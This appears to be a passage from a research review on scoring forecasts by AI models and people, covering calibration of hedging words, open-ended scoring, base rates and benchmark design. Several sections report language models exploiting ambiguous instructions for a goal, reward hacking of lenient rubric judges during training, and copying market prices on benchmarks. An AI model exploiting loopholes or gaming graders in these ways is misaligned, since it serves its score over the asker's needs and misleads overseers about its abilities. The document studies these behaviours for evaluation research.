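| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 0.0093 |
| Words of estimative probability | 7 | 0.0017 |
| Whole percentages | 101 | less than 0.00001 |

This calculation assumes that the finer distinctions carry information. Many foreign policy analysts doubt this, arguing that world politics is too complex for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, and that a precise number only gives an illusion of rigour. Rounding could even help overconfident forecasters. If events that a forecaster puts at 98% happen only 90% of the time, rounding those forecasts to 93%, the middle of the top band, improves the score.

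Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave numerical probabilities on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Friedman and colleagues rounded these probabilities to match common verbal scales and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

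This is good evidence that people's finer distinctions carry information, at least on questions clear enough to resolve, as the tournament required. But it measures only the loss from rounding, and misreading a forecast can cause a much larger loss. If Kennedy took "a fair chance" to mean 60% when the right figure was 30%, the misunderstanding worsened the expected Brier score by 0.09, about fifty times the average loss from rounding into seven bins.

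### How language models use these words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave most of the others higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

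Models also assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do, so if a medical chatbot writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may infer a lower probability than the one behind the chatbot's answer. This risk exists only if models use such words in the same sense when writing as when reading. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 6.6 points away. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

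How a model reads a word is a separate matter from how often it is right when it writes that word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the latter in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* They compiled human values for 115 expressions from earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings behind each value. They then had models answer exam-style questions in hedged language, and fitted the value for each phrase that best explained which answers were correct. These are some of the values for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on science questions:

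| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 67.7% |
| "very likely" | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| "likely" | 65.5% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

The individual numbers may be unreliable, since the zero for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers, and "very likely" has exactly the same value as "can" and "reasonable to assume". But there is other evidence of a mismatch. Duan and colleagues used the human values to turn GPT-4o's hedges on a set of school arithmetic problems into confidence levels. These levels separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than chance. A model can thus interpret probability words much as people do and still mislead people when it uses them to describe its own answers.

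### Scoring the reader's forecast

A scorer could avoid dictionaries by asking what a reader concludes from the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. In their example, a doctor uses a case report written by a language model to diagnose a patient. The doctor assigns probabilities to the possible conditions after reading the report, and the scorer applies the scoring rule to those probabilities. If the doctor gives the true condition 80%, the report gets a log score of ln 0.8, or −0.22. Band and colleagues extended the term "linguistic calibration", which earlier researchers had used for single claims, to longer texts. They call a text linguistically calibrated if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

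They used this definition to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, in two steps. First, Llama wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model condensed them into one paragraph and turned the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence, so a claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs might come with "I am 90% sure". They trained Llama to imitate these summaries. Second, Llama wrote new paragraphs, a simulated reader used them to answer related questions, and Llama was rewarded with the log score of the reader's forecast. In evaluations with both human and AI readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

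The weakness of the method is that the score depends on the reader as well as the text. Suppose the events a model calls "possible" happen half the time. The model's expected log score is −0.69 if the reader takes "possible" to mean 50%, but −1.52 if the reader takes it to mean 5%. The human studies found both readings to be common, so a developer could change a model's score substantially by choosing different readers.

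Using an AI system as the reader makes scoring cheap and repeatable, but the system's prior information can bias the score. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and others, who found that language models interpret a phrase expressing uncertainty as a higher probability when they rate the accompanying statement as true. The effect was much larger than in people. An AI reader that already has the answer might therefore give a high score to a useless paragraph. One safeguard would be to have the reader make a forecast before and after seeing the text, and to score the text only on the improvement.

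Later work has tried to make writers and readers agree on what hedges mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges according to the average probability that people assign to each of 35 common expressions. This should help the average reader, but not someone who takes "possible" to mean a probability near zero.

Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, instead uses the fitted values to interpret each model's hedges. On the arithmetic problems, it raised the chance that a right answer from GPT-4o got higher confidence than a wrong one from 41% to about 60%. Random confidence scores would give 50%. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others, though how well varied by model.

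Scoring hedged text with a fitted reader can make it look much more useful than it is to ordinary users. Suppose the answers that GPT-4o calls "very likely" are right 35.5% of the time. A fitted reader, who knows this, gets an expected log score of −0.65. Someone who uses the human value of 85.3% gets −1.29, which is worse than ignoring the answer and saying 50%. The fitted score measures how much information the words contain, so a developer who wants to know whether users will be misled needs the ordinary reader's score instead.

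Most of these difficulties disappear if the forecaster states a number. Someone still has to interpret hedged text when the source gives no numbers, as with an old intelligence report or a newspaper column.

### When the answer itself is vague

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) connect the two kinds of vagueness by treating a hedged statement as a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a probability attached. A larger set is less specific but more likely to contain the true answer, so a model can become more reliable simply by giving vaguer answers.

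This trade-off matters most in open-ended forecasting, where the forecaster has to supply the answer as well as the probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) train models to do this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One of their questions asks for the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, with a deadline of 17 July 2025. The forecaster gives a short answer, y, and a confidence, q, that it is right. Another language model then judges whether y means the same as the true answer, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The score, for which higher is better, is:

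1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

A forecast with zero confidence always scores zero. Chandak and colleagues track one model's forecasts during training on the question of which country would face a new 25% US tariff, where the correct answer was India. Before training, the model said South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. Late in training it was still wrong, but its confidence had fallen to 30% and it scored −0.09.

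If the chance that the judge will accept the answer is p, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The forecaster does best by honestly reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. This works well when the possible answers are mutually exclusive. For example, a forecaster who gives one candidate a 40% chance of becoming prime minister and another 35% should name the first and report 40%.

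The score counts only one guess, so the forecaster gets no credit for knowing that the other candidate has a 35% chance. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every answer the forecaster does not name as having no chance. If forecasters could list several candidates with separate probabilities, they would earn the sum of the squared probabilities under the full version of the Brier score. Here that is 0.16 + 0.1225, or about 0.28, plus a little for any further candidates.

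A more serious problem appears when one acceptable answer includes another. Suppose the question is "What will happen on the border next month?" A forecaster could answer "tensions will rise", which the judge has a 90% chance of accepting, or "a soldier will die in an exchange of fire", which has a 40% chance. If the forecaster states these probabilities as its confidence, the vague answer scores 0.9² = 0.81 on average and the precise one scores 0.4² = 0.16. The score is proper in the sense that it rewards honest confidence in whichever answer the forecaster gives, but it also rewards choosing an answer that is hard to get wrong. Whether models learn to exploit this incentive is an empirical question.

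### Scoring in bits gained over the base rate

One remedy is to compare each forecast with the base rate of the answer given. Let b be the base rate, in this case the share of past months in which the judge would have accepted the answer. The gain, measured in bits, is:

log₂(q/b) if the answer is right

log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − b)] if the answer is wrong

A gain of one bit means that the forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the base rate did. A forecaster who repeats the base rate gains nothing. Once the forecaster has chosen an answer, the base rate b is fixed, so the formula is a log score with a constant subtracted for each outcome. The forecaster therefore still maximizes its expected score by reporting its true confidence.

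Suppose the judge would have accepted "tensions will rise" in 85% of past months, and that a soldier died in an exchange of fire in 5% of them. The two answers then compare as follows:

| Answer | Base rate | Confidence | Expected open-ended score | Bits if right | Bits if wrong | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tensions will rise" | 85% | 90% | 0.81 | +0.08 | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| "A soldier will die in an exchange of fire" | 5% | 40% | 0.16 | +3.00 | −0.66 | 0.80 |

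The expected gain on the precise answer is 0.4 × 3.00 − 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.80 bits, about fifty times the gain on the vague one. The vague answer gains little because anyone who knew the border's history already expected tensions to rise, while the precise answer raises the probability of a soldier's death eightfold.

The same correction works with the Brier score, where the expected improvement over the base rate is (p − b)². The vague answer scores 0.0025 and the precise one 0.1225. The two versions differ more on very rare events. Learning that a disaster with a base rate of one in a thousand now has a 5% chance is worth 0.0024 on the Brier version, slightly less than the vague answer about tensions. In bits it is worth 0.21, about thirteen times as much as the vague answer. Scoring in bits therefore suits people who need early warning of unusual events.

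*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) provides a precedent for scoring against a baseline. Its benchmark includes confidence values based on the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. As on Metaculus, the values compare the log score with that of a uniform guess. This rewards specificity when a question asks for a date or a quantity. If the question is which month something will happen in, a forecaster who gives every month the same probability gains nothing, while one who puts all the probability on the right month gains log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

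For yes-or-no questions, however, the uniform guess is 50%, and using it as the baseline would not solve the border problem. The vague answer would still gain 0.53 bits on average, and the precise one only 0.03. To solve the problem, the baseline must be the base rate of the particular answer.

### Who should supply the base rates?

The forecaster must not set its own base rates. If it claimed that tensions rise in only 10% of months, its vague answer would gain 2.5 bits on average instead of 0.02. The scorer, or a separate model working for the scorer, has to estimate the base rate from the question and the answer alone. It should do so before anyone knows the outcome, because events tend to seem more likely in hindsight.

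To score a vague answer, the scorer needs to know how often the judge would have accepted it in the past, which no historical database records. The most direct method is to show the same judge news summaries from, say, 100 earlier months and count how often it accepts "tensions will rise". The count would also show how lenient the judge is. Doing this for every answer would be expensive, and it is impossible for events without a history, such as the first use of a new technology.

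Even with good records, the scorer has to choose which past cases to count. Soldiers may have died on the border in 5% of all months but in 30% of the months that followed a troop build-up. If troops are building up now, 30% is arguably the right base rate. A forecast of 40% then gains only 0.03 bits over the base rate, compared with 0.80 bits if the base rate is 5%. Both figures are correct, but scoring against 5% credits the forecaster for noticing the troops, while scoring against 30% credits only what the forecaster adds to that knowledge. Scorers need to decide which cases to count in advance and apply the same choice to every forecaster.

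Forecasters who choose their own answers can also search for errors in the scorer's base rates. Suppose the scorer sets a base rate of 10% for an event that happens 20% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the true base rate gains 0.06 bits, four times as much as the forecaster with some insight into rising tensions. Such errors would roughly cancel out if the forecaster chose answers at random, but not if a model learns over thousands of training questions which answers have base rates that are too low.

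Forecasters can also make an answer more specific without making it more useful. About one month in seven contains a Friday the 13th. If next month is one of them, the forecaster could answer "a soldier will die in an exchange of fire, in a month with a Friday the 13th". A scorer who multiplied the two base rates would get 0.7%, which would raise the expected gain from 0.80 to 1.89 bits. The scorer can prevent this by treating calendar facts as already known. Adding a detail that the forecaster can't predict, such as the result of a coin toss, lowers the expected gain.

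### Fixed formats and strict matching

Preventing vague answers is simpler than correcting for them afterwards. A question can set the answer's format and level of detail, and a strict judge can reject anything less specific. If the answer must be one person's full name, "a member of the government" is wrong. The acceptable answers then exclude each other, so a forecaster trying to earn p² has to name the most likely one. CruxBench, another benchmark, applies a similar principle to questions and gives zero credit for any that cannot be resolved.

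OpenForesight, the set of about 52,000 training questions that Chandak and colleagues built, uses this approach. They began with about 248,000 news articles, and a language model wrote up to three questions about each. The resolution criteria had to include a source of truth, a date and an accepted answer format. If the answer was a date, the format had to specify the year, the month or the exact day. The answer had to be unique and appear word for word in the article, and it usually had to be no more than three words long.

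A second model then checked the questions and rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. It was also told to reject any question with more than one right answer. Chandak and colleagues applied the same rule by hand to the test set. In their example, they would reject a question asking which company invested in a certain firm in July 2025 if the article named several investors. After all the filters, including one for numerical answers and one for questions that gave away their own answer, only 7% of the original questions remained.

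Chandak and colleagues instructed the judge used in training, a small model called Qwen3-4B, to match answers strictly but allow differences in capitalization and common aliases. For the final tests, they switched to Llama 4 Scout in case their forecaster had learned to exploit Qwen's weaknesses. On 207 questions checked by hand, the two judges agreed about 97% of the time, and the researchers agreed with the judges in more than 95% of cases. This is reassuring for short names, which make up much of the data (about 45% of the answers are names of people and 20% are locations). It is weaker evidence of how the judges would handle a longer or looser answer.

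Strict matching has a drawback too, because it ignores how close a wrong answer is. One question asked when New York City would certify the results of its Democratic mayoral primary. The answer was 15 July, and the trained model said 15 August with 20% confidence. It lost 0.04, the same as it would have lost for saying 25 December. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a date in a standard format and measuring the error in days, so closer dates score better. This works for dates and quantities, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two candidates for prime minister.

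Strict scoring also discourages models from answering. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the open-ended score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A precise guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average under this score, so training did little to encourage such guesses. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

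If the judge accepted vague answers, the extra point would increase their advantage. In the border example, the expected reward would be 1.71 for "tensions will rise" and 0.56 for the soldier's death, widening the gap from 0.65 to 1.15. OpenForesight therefore relies on its question formats and judge, not its scoring rule, to guard against vagueness. Other open-ended benchmarks need the same protection. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures forecast quality mainly by plain accuracy and records an answer format for each question.

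Fixed formats also limit what anyone can ask. A name or a date can answer "Who will be the next prime minister?" but not "How will the new tariffs change the economy?" Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because they see no clear way to grade them. One option is to use Band and colleagues' method, having a reader study a long forecast about the tariffs and then answer precise questions about prices, jobs and trade. A vague forecast would help little with these questions, so it would score poorly, and the scorer would not need base rates. However, the scorer would have to write the questions and hide them from the forecaster, and a forecast would get no credit for predicting something the scorer had not thought to ask about.

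## Do language models exploit ambiguous resolution criteria?

Scoring rules reward a forecaster for predicting how the resolver will decide and, if it writes its own answers, for choosing vague ones. It is hard to tell whether language models respond to these incentives, because a good score on an ambiguous question can come from several kinds of behaviour, including some that a forecaster should engage in.

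### Skill, exploitation and bad tests

If the resolution criteria for "Will Waymo expand to London?" require a paying passenger, a model that forecasts the first paid ride and ignores the press releases is showing skill in reading the criteria correctly. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* instructs agents to first identify the exact event, source and date, because even a well-reasoned forecast of the wrong quantity is worthless.

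If the criteria allow both a strict and a loose reading, a model may study how strict the resolver has been. A proper scoring rule rewards this, so the fault is in the question. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting, gives a clear example from Kalshi, an American prediction market. A contract would resolve Yes if a certain Claude model was the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026, but its rule did not name a ranking. Any forecast would have been partly a guess about which ranking Kalshi would consult, and the study excluded the contract.

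A model that writes its own answer can also make a vague prediction, such as "Waymo will strengthen its position in London," and rely on a lenient grader to accept it. The grader is at fault for accepting such an answer, and so is the model if it could have given a more precise one.

Finally, a model can score well without forecasting, for instance by copying the price on a betting site. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants an accurate number, but it is a flaw in a test meant to measure independent forecasting.

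A model exploits an ambiguous criterion only if it understands what the asker wants and supplies something else because it scores better. Scores alone cannot show whether a model has done this. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that an American rescue operation did not meet the contract's terms, but the market resolved against them. One statistical method classifies those traders as unskilled, although they were responding sensibly to public information about an unclear criterion. According to the paper, no known measure separates skill at predicting events from skill at predicting how a criterion will be applied.

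### Loopholes in instructions

The closest experiment tested how models follow instructions rather than how they forecast. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In the simplest task, a model has a stock of objects, such as 100 gold rings, and is told to keep as many as it can but to comply with the user, who asks for "some gold rings". Giving one ring literally satisfies the request, though the user almost certainly wanted more.

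Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B exploited the loophole by giving away a single object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to give more than one object. The models that exploited the loophole did so whether they had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive, whereas a person would probably give away more paper clips than sports cars.

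Choi and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the request by asking them separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B and all three proprietary models answered correctly every time, so misunderstanding cannot explain why Llama gave away one ring.

A second task used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the terms are grouped. In one card game, a card earned 10 points if it was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a black, heart-shaped card with an H. It first concluded that the H was enough for 10 points. Then it noted that its goal was to get as many points as possible, found a second reading in which only diamond-shaped cards could earn 10 points, and claimed 90.

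Each rule also appeared with its payouts swapped, so a model that always read it the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means always choosing the more profitable reading. Among the proprietary models, Claude exploited the rules most, followed by Gemini and GPT-4o, but even Claude fell far short of 100. The larger models nearly always followed the rules when there was only one reading, and they correctly identified that the opponent would want them to get fewer points.

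The same task with tax laws is weaker evidence, because choosing the lower tax bill isn't exploitation if it reflects a sincere belief that the government would prefer it. Larger models tended to choose the reading with the lower bill, but many of them also picked it as the one the government would prefer. Llama-3.1-70B picked the higher payment as the government's preference in only 7% of cases. Some models cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue.

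Choi and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, versions of Qwen with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and none exploited the loopholes. The smallest sometimes chose the lower tax rate, but only because it tended to pick the smaller number regardless of the rule. The two largest understood what "some" meant. It is unclear why the models complied, and the result may not extend to larger reasoning models. All the models in the experiment, including those that did exploit loopholes, date from 2024 or early 2025, so the findings may not hold for the models of late 2026.

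The experiment does show that some models can identify two readings of a sentence and choose between them according to a goal. Forecasting prompts often supply a goal too, by stating that the model's forecasts will be scored. But a yes-or-no forecaster has less opportunity to exploit an ambiguity. In the ring task, the model acted on its own reading and kept the other 99 rings. A forecaster who takes "expand" to mean a press release gains nothing unless the resolver independently interprets it the same way. Open-ended forecasting is much closer to the ring task, because the model's own wording helps determine what counts as correct.

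### Training on written criteria

The explanations written by Choi and colleagues' models suggest that the models found the loopholes by reasoning. Training can lead to similar behaviour without such reasoning. If a grader sometimes rewards answers that meet a criterion's wording but not its intent, training makes those answers more common.

Developers often train models on open-ended tasks with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can therefore make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a report on a border dispute gives 5 points for stating the probability of war and 2 points for each of five easier criteria, such as naming the parties. A report that leaves out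 the probability but meets the other criteria gets 10 of the 15 points, while one that states the probability and meets only one easy criterion gets 7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's improvement under rubric-based training is real. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's decision as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

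With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On a separate set of medical tests with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

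Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. In another 21%, the judge accepted an answer for being on the right topic, although it did not make the precise claim the criterion required. A judge that accepts "tensions will rise" as a prediction of a soldier's death makes the same mistake. The mix of causes barely changed during training, so the model benefited from the same mistakes more often and does not seem to have found new ways to earn wrong credit.

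A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Leading models given the medical rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and with more errors. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% concerned accuracy or things to leave out. All the judges in this comparison were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated.

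One possible response is to stop the model from adapting to a single rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare rubric exploitation to overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of one set of data. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a similar logic and randomly omits some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing the rubric before training.

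These results apply fairly directly to models trained on open-ended forecasts with an AI judge, where a lenient judge would encourage vague predictions. They apply much less to yes-or-no questions, because the resolver decides what happened without seeing the forecast, so the model cannot improve its score through wording.

### Copying market prices

The best-documented shortcut in forecasting is copying an existing forecast, which doesn't require ambiguous resolution criteria. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from prediction platforms. On one of its two leaderboards, models see the platform's current forecast in the prompt. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that several models copied it. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the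 platform forecasts in its prompts. They matched exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than a high correlation alone, since two good forecasters should often agree without copying. GPT-4.5 also outperformed all other models on the market questions, including several newer ones, which suggests that copying improved its score.

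The companies and researchers involved disagree about how common this is now. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) suggests that other entrants probably look up live prices when they submit their forecasts. It offers no direct evidence, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts that compete with AI. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), the company calls the question of whether the leading systems forecast independently "entirely unexplored".

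Some evidence appeared a month later in *The Copier Line*, by a forum user called Dominus, who published the method behind the figures. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 scored significantly worse on market questions than the market price they were shown, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own test models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most models evidently rely on the price but would score higher by copying it exactly.

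It isn't dishonest for a model to use the market price, which is good evidence and which human forecasters use too. One ForecastBench superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. But if a test supplies the price and then reports the total score, the model gets credit for the traders' work. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, which makes it safe to show the system that forecast.

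Copying market prices also makes ambiguity harder to study, because the price on an ambiguous question already includes traders' guesses about how the resolver will rule. A model that copied the price of the Zelenskyy suit market would have said 20% or less and scored well. It would have looked as if it had studied the past rulings of UMA's voters, even if it knew nothing about UMA.

Human forecasting contests have similar shortcuts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that when a platform compares each forecaster's Brier score with the average of the others' scores, submitting the crowd's average forecast never does worse than skipping a question. They also show that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between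 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected score on it would be worse than 0.16.

Ambiguity pushes questions into this range. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that Waymo will carry a paying passenger would answer a clear question about it, but would skip the ambiguous version, where the best forecast is 34%. ForecastBench removes most of the incentive to skip by requiring models to answer nearly every question and entering 50% for any they leave blank.

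### Betting on one shared unknown

A forecaster can increase its chance of finishing first by gambling on something that affects many questions at once, such as an election, even though this worsens its expected score, as in the hidden coin example. Among ten equally skilled, honest forecasters, each has a one in ten chance of finishing first. If one of them instead gambles on one of two equally likely election results, its chance rises to almost one in two, with enough questions. Prizes for the top places therefore undo the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) notes that most real forecasting contests reward only the highest-ranked forecasters.

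Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions with numerical answers and about 30 players, one of whom knew the correct probabilities. When this player reported them honestly, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% expected for a player with no special skill. Perfect knowledge was therefore only a small advantage in such a short contest. When the player distorted its forecasts on two questions, its chance rose to 17.3%. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because 17.3% was the best result among many noisy simulations.

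The five questions were independent, and the benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once a contest had about ten questions. A shared unknown such as an election is a bigger problem because adding more questions that depend on it doesn't help.

The resolver's strictness can also be an unknown shared across questions. Suppose one person resolves a whole contest of questions like the Waymo one, with a 60% chance of being strict throughout and a 40% chance of being lenient throughout. The honest forecast is still 34% on every question, and a gambler who assumes a strict resolver and forecasts 10% still has a worse expected score. But if the resolver is strict, the gambler averages 0.090 and the honest forecaster 0.148, so the gambler has about a 60% chance of beating every honest rival.

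People do gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each forecast. They do not show that language models do the same. A model would have to make the same assumption across many separate questions, and Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent.

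But a developer can produce the same result by accident. If they test many models with different biases over a single period and keep the one with the best score, that model may well be the one whose overconfidence happened to match events. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each, so that no single election affects all of them.

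### When models misread the question

There is also evidence that ambiguity lowers models' scores. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 questions from prediction platforms, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts per question. One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, a model assumed MATS was an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and correctly answered Yes. With news, it assumed MATS was the Mid-America Trucking Show, which opens registration months earlier, and answered No.

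Karkar and Chopra call this "definition drift". They give one detailed example and do not report how often it happened, so its overall effect on accuracy is unknown. Adding news did sometimes lower accuracy a lot. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%, but that is a change from 17 to 10 correct answers out of 25, and some of it may have come from giving too much weight to rumours or recent events. The models saw only the question and the date it was written. The full resolution criteria would probably have made clear which MATS was meant, so the error is partly due to how the test was set up.

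The prompt in this study also seems to have been ambiguous. It asked for a Yes or No answer and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, without specifying whether this meant confidence in the answer or the probability of Yes. The scoring formula treated it as the probability of Yes. On geopolitical questions without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, its score would have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 sometimes answered No, gave a high number as its confidence in that answer, and was scored as if it had predicted Yes.

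Models often fail to notice ambiguity when nothing draws their attention to it. For example, the Gemini resolvers that Bosse and colleagues used were never ready to annul a question. The resolver in *CruxBench* (2026) is explicitly instructed to declare a question unresolvable if its criteria are ambiguous or contradictory. This would remove the reward for guessing the right reading, but only if the resolver notices that there is more than one. The loophole experiment is consistent with these failures because its models had a goal that gave them a reason to look for another reading, and the ambiguity was in a single short sentence.

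### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment seems to have varied the ambiguity of resolution criteria and measured whether models exploit it, though one could be built from existing parts.

The researchers would write three versions of a question about each of a few hundred future events. For a Waymo expansion, the narrow version would require a paying passenger, the broad version would accept an announcement, and the ambiguous version would say only "expand". Bosse and colleagues' prompt for rating a question's clarity from 0 to 100 could help with a first selection. Two people would then resolve practice cases separately to confirm that readers disagree about how to resolve only the ambiguous versions.

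A model would forecast each version in a separate session, because seeing them together would make the ambiguity obvious. If it gives probabilities n, b and a to the narrow, broad and ambiguous versions, the weight it places on the broad reading is

w = (a − n) / (b − n).

With forecasts of 10%, 70% and 34%, the weight is 24/60, or 0.4. The researchers would then change one feature of the prompt at a time:

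| What the researchers change | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or broad criteria | The two forecasts differ | The model reads the fine print |
| Past rulings by a strict or a lenient resolver | The weight w shifts | The model predicts the resolver |
| A market price in the prompt | The forecast moves to the price | The model copies |
| A strict or a lenient judge, when the model writes its own answer | Answers become vaguer under the lenient judge | The model chooses wording to suit the grader |

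None of these results alone would show that a model was putting its score ahead of the asker's needs. To test that, the prompt would also have to include who needs the forecast and why. Suppose a transport planner wants to know about paying passengers, but the resolver is known to accept announcements. The planner needs the 10% chance of paying passengers, but reporting the 70% chance of an announcement would earn the best score. A model could report 70% without misleading anyone if it explained that this was the chance of an announcement. It would be exploiting the ambiguity if it reported 70% without comment but, when asked separately, could identify that the planner cares about passengers. This test follows the check that Choi and colleagues used for "some".

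Most of the experiment could be run before the events happen, because the forecasts show how the model responds. Outcomes would be needed only to find out whether the behaviour improves scores. The experiment would also not need to be very large. If information about the resolver moved forecasts by an average of 3 percentage points, and those shifts had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, about 280 questions would be enough for the average to reach twice its standard error.

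A further stage would test the effect of training. Researchers could train one copy of a model on clear questions and another on ambiguous ones, or use a lenient judge for one and a strict judge for the other, and then give both copies the same new questions. For open-ended answers, they could measure the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects, as *Rubric Dropout* does. If that share rose only in the copy trained with the lenient judge, that copy would have learned to exploit vagueness during training, even if it never mentioned a loophole in its reasoning.

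## How can important questions count for more without rewarding dishonest forecasts?

A plain average does not give questions equal influence, so it could favour the wrong forecaster even if every question had one clear reading. An organiser can correct this by multiplying each question's score by an importance weight before averaging. Only some ways of weighting reward honest forecasts.

### The weights hidden in a plain average

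In the example from Paleka and colleagues, where half of the questions were coin tosses and half were events with a 5% chance, modest skill on the coin tosses beat perfect foresight about the rare events. The most that skill can gain over simply forecasting the base rate b is b(1 − b) on the Brier score and −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) on the log score. Each limit acts as a hidden weight:

| Base rate | Most that skill can gain, Brier score | Relative to a coin toss | Most that skill can gain, log score | Relative to a coin toss |
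|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
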